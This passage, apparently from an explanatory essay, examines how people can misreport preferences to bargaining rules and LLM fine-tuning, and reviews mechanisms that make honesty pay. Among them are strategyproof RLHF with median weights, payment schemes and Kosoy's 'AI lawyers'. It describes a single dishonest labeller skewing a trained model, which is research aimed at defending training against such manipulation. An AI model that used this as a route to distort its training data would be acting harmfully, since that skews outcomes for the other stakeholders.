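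DiBS has a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues show that exaggerating the size of one's costs achieves nothing, but a user can still gain by lying about their favourite point. If Ana wants the room at 16°C and Ben wants it at 24°C, DiBS sets it to 20°C. If Ana claims to want 12°C, DiBS sets it to 18°C.

Some lies mainly undo the effects of the rule. When Ana and Ben divided a pie under the KS solution, Ben got 38% because he was risk averse. He would have got half by pretending to be risk neutral. In 1981 the economist Joel Sobel analysed such distortions by treating people's reports as moves in a game. He studied a family of bargaining rules that includes KS and Nash, with some limits on what people can claim. He found that one equilibrium gives people what they would get by starting with equal shares and trading at market prices. If Ana and Ben each started with half the decisions about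 Saturdays and half of those about dinners, they would trade until she decided all the Saturdays and he decided all the dinners. Honest bargaining could not improve on that outcome, but the reporting game can have other equilibria.

### Making honesty pay

In Moulin's 1984 auction, two users each bid a probability that talks will collapse, and the lower bidder proposes a plan. The auction leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without either user having to report their utilities.

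Ana can't gain by changing her bid from the equilibrium of about 35%. If she bid 30%, she would have to offer Ben 70% of his best case and would keep only 6.27. If she bid higher, Ben would make the proposal and offer her 65% of her best case. Ben could pretend to dislike her offer, but he would then face a 35% chance of spending Saturday at home.

However, the friends need to know each other's preferences well to bid correctly, which is plausible for friends but not for strangers on a forum. The assistant must also be willing to let the talks fail, even if it could easily find a plan that both would prefer to no agreement.

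A general result limits what any rule can achieve if it relies only on users' reported preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one dishonest labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for training a model on several people's comparisons. In their example, the labeller disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

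If a method never rewards lying, its worst-case average welfare is at most 1/k of the best possible, where k is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

Picking one user at random and carrying out that user's favourite plan also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a user's report matters only if that user is picked. For Ana and Ben, this gives (5, 2) on average, or half of each friend's best case. The KS solution improves on this only by using information about compromises, which users can misreport.

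Kleine Buening and colleagues accept slightly less honest reporting in exchange for much better results. In their remedy, the developer fits a separate set of reward weights for each labeller, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model on a cautious estimate of these medians. Extreme reports have little effect on a median. If three housemates want 16, 20 and 24°C, the median is 20°C, and it doesn't change if the first claims to want 10°C. The average, which DiBS would choose, falls to 18°C.

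They prove that the gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, and that the model approaches the highest average welfare as the number of labellers also grows. The result requires that the model can adjust each feature independently. It also doesn't help Ana and Ben, because with only two people, neither is in the middle. The median of each feature follows the majority, so the method gives up the protection for minorities that attracts people to the KS solution.

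Payments are another way to encourage honesty. Cai and colleagues' list of proposals for strategic reporting includes a mechanism from *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A provider trains one model for several groups, maximising the sum of their rewards minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Each group then pays for the loss its participation causes the others.

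If Ana and Ben measured their Saturday utilities in dollars and the assistant maximised the sum, it would choose the long hike. Without Ana, it would choose the two films, worth $4 to Ben, so Ana would pay the provider $4. Exaggerating her love of hiking wouldn't lower this payment, because her report affects what she pays only by changing the plan.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 on pairs of groups with different priorities, such as harmlessness and humour. Groups got a model they liked better by exaggerating their size or playing down what the other group wanted, but with the payments in place, honesty was the best strategy in every case. The payments require the objective to be a sum, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, they don't extend to the Nash product or the smallest reward. For the same reason, they don't extend to the smallest relative gain.

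Repeated feedback makes a third approach possible. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) adjusts labellers' weights over time so that honest feedback is their best strategy. If the developer averages everybody's feedback, the total loss compared with following the most accurate labeller grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the paper's mechanism, 100 times as many rounds lead to only about 10 times the loss. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies the harder case in which the platform asks only one worker in each round. But looking for the most accurate labeller only makes sense if there is a right answer, and Ana and Ben want different things.

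### AI lawyers

Money is also of little use in Kosoy's proposal, where everyone alive bargains over what a powerful AI system should do. She suggested giving each user a virtual "AI lawyer" that enters the best possible report on their behalf. Users would have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled manipulators would have no advantage. Kosoy acknowledged that the result wouldn't be the true bargaining solution, because the lawyers would still misreport their clients' preferences to each other.

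Wei Dai objected that, because the fallback is everyone's death, a lawyer could rule out a tolerable outcome by claiming that its client would rather die, and so force the others towards an outcome its client prefers. Each lie slightly raises the chance that no acceptable outcome is left. The lawyers would exaggerate until the extra risk outweighed the benefit to their clients, so Dai concluded that the probability of everyone dying couldn't be zero.

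Ana and Ben could run into the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Ana claims to have an alternative worth 6.5 to her, and Ben claims one worth 3 to him. Either claim alone would leave room for an agreement, but the two together leave none, because any lottery that gives Ana at least 6.5 gives Ben at most 2.63. Both would stay at home, although Ana would have received 6.52 and Ben 2.61 if they had bargained honestly.

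Dai compared the problem to overuse of a common resource, since each lawyer ignores most of the harm its lies do to others. He also noted that a milder fallback would make the problem more likely, because the lawyers would take more risks if they knew that failure wouldn't really kill everyone.

Kosoy agreed that her solution wasn't very satisfactory and listed some alternatives. A less powerful AI system might first help to create digital copies of people's minds for the main system to inspect. It might instead build perfect lie detectors, though she wasn't sure that these could detect self-deception. The main system could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. It could also learn from how people behaved before they had a reason to mislead it, if the records contain enough information.

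For an ordinary shared assistant, past behaviour is probably the most practical of these sources. If Ana chose a walk and a film on many Saturdays when she was free to go hiking, she can't easily claim that she barely enjoys them. But once she knows that the assistant learns from what she does on Saturdays, she has a reason to go hiking more often than she would like.
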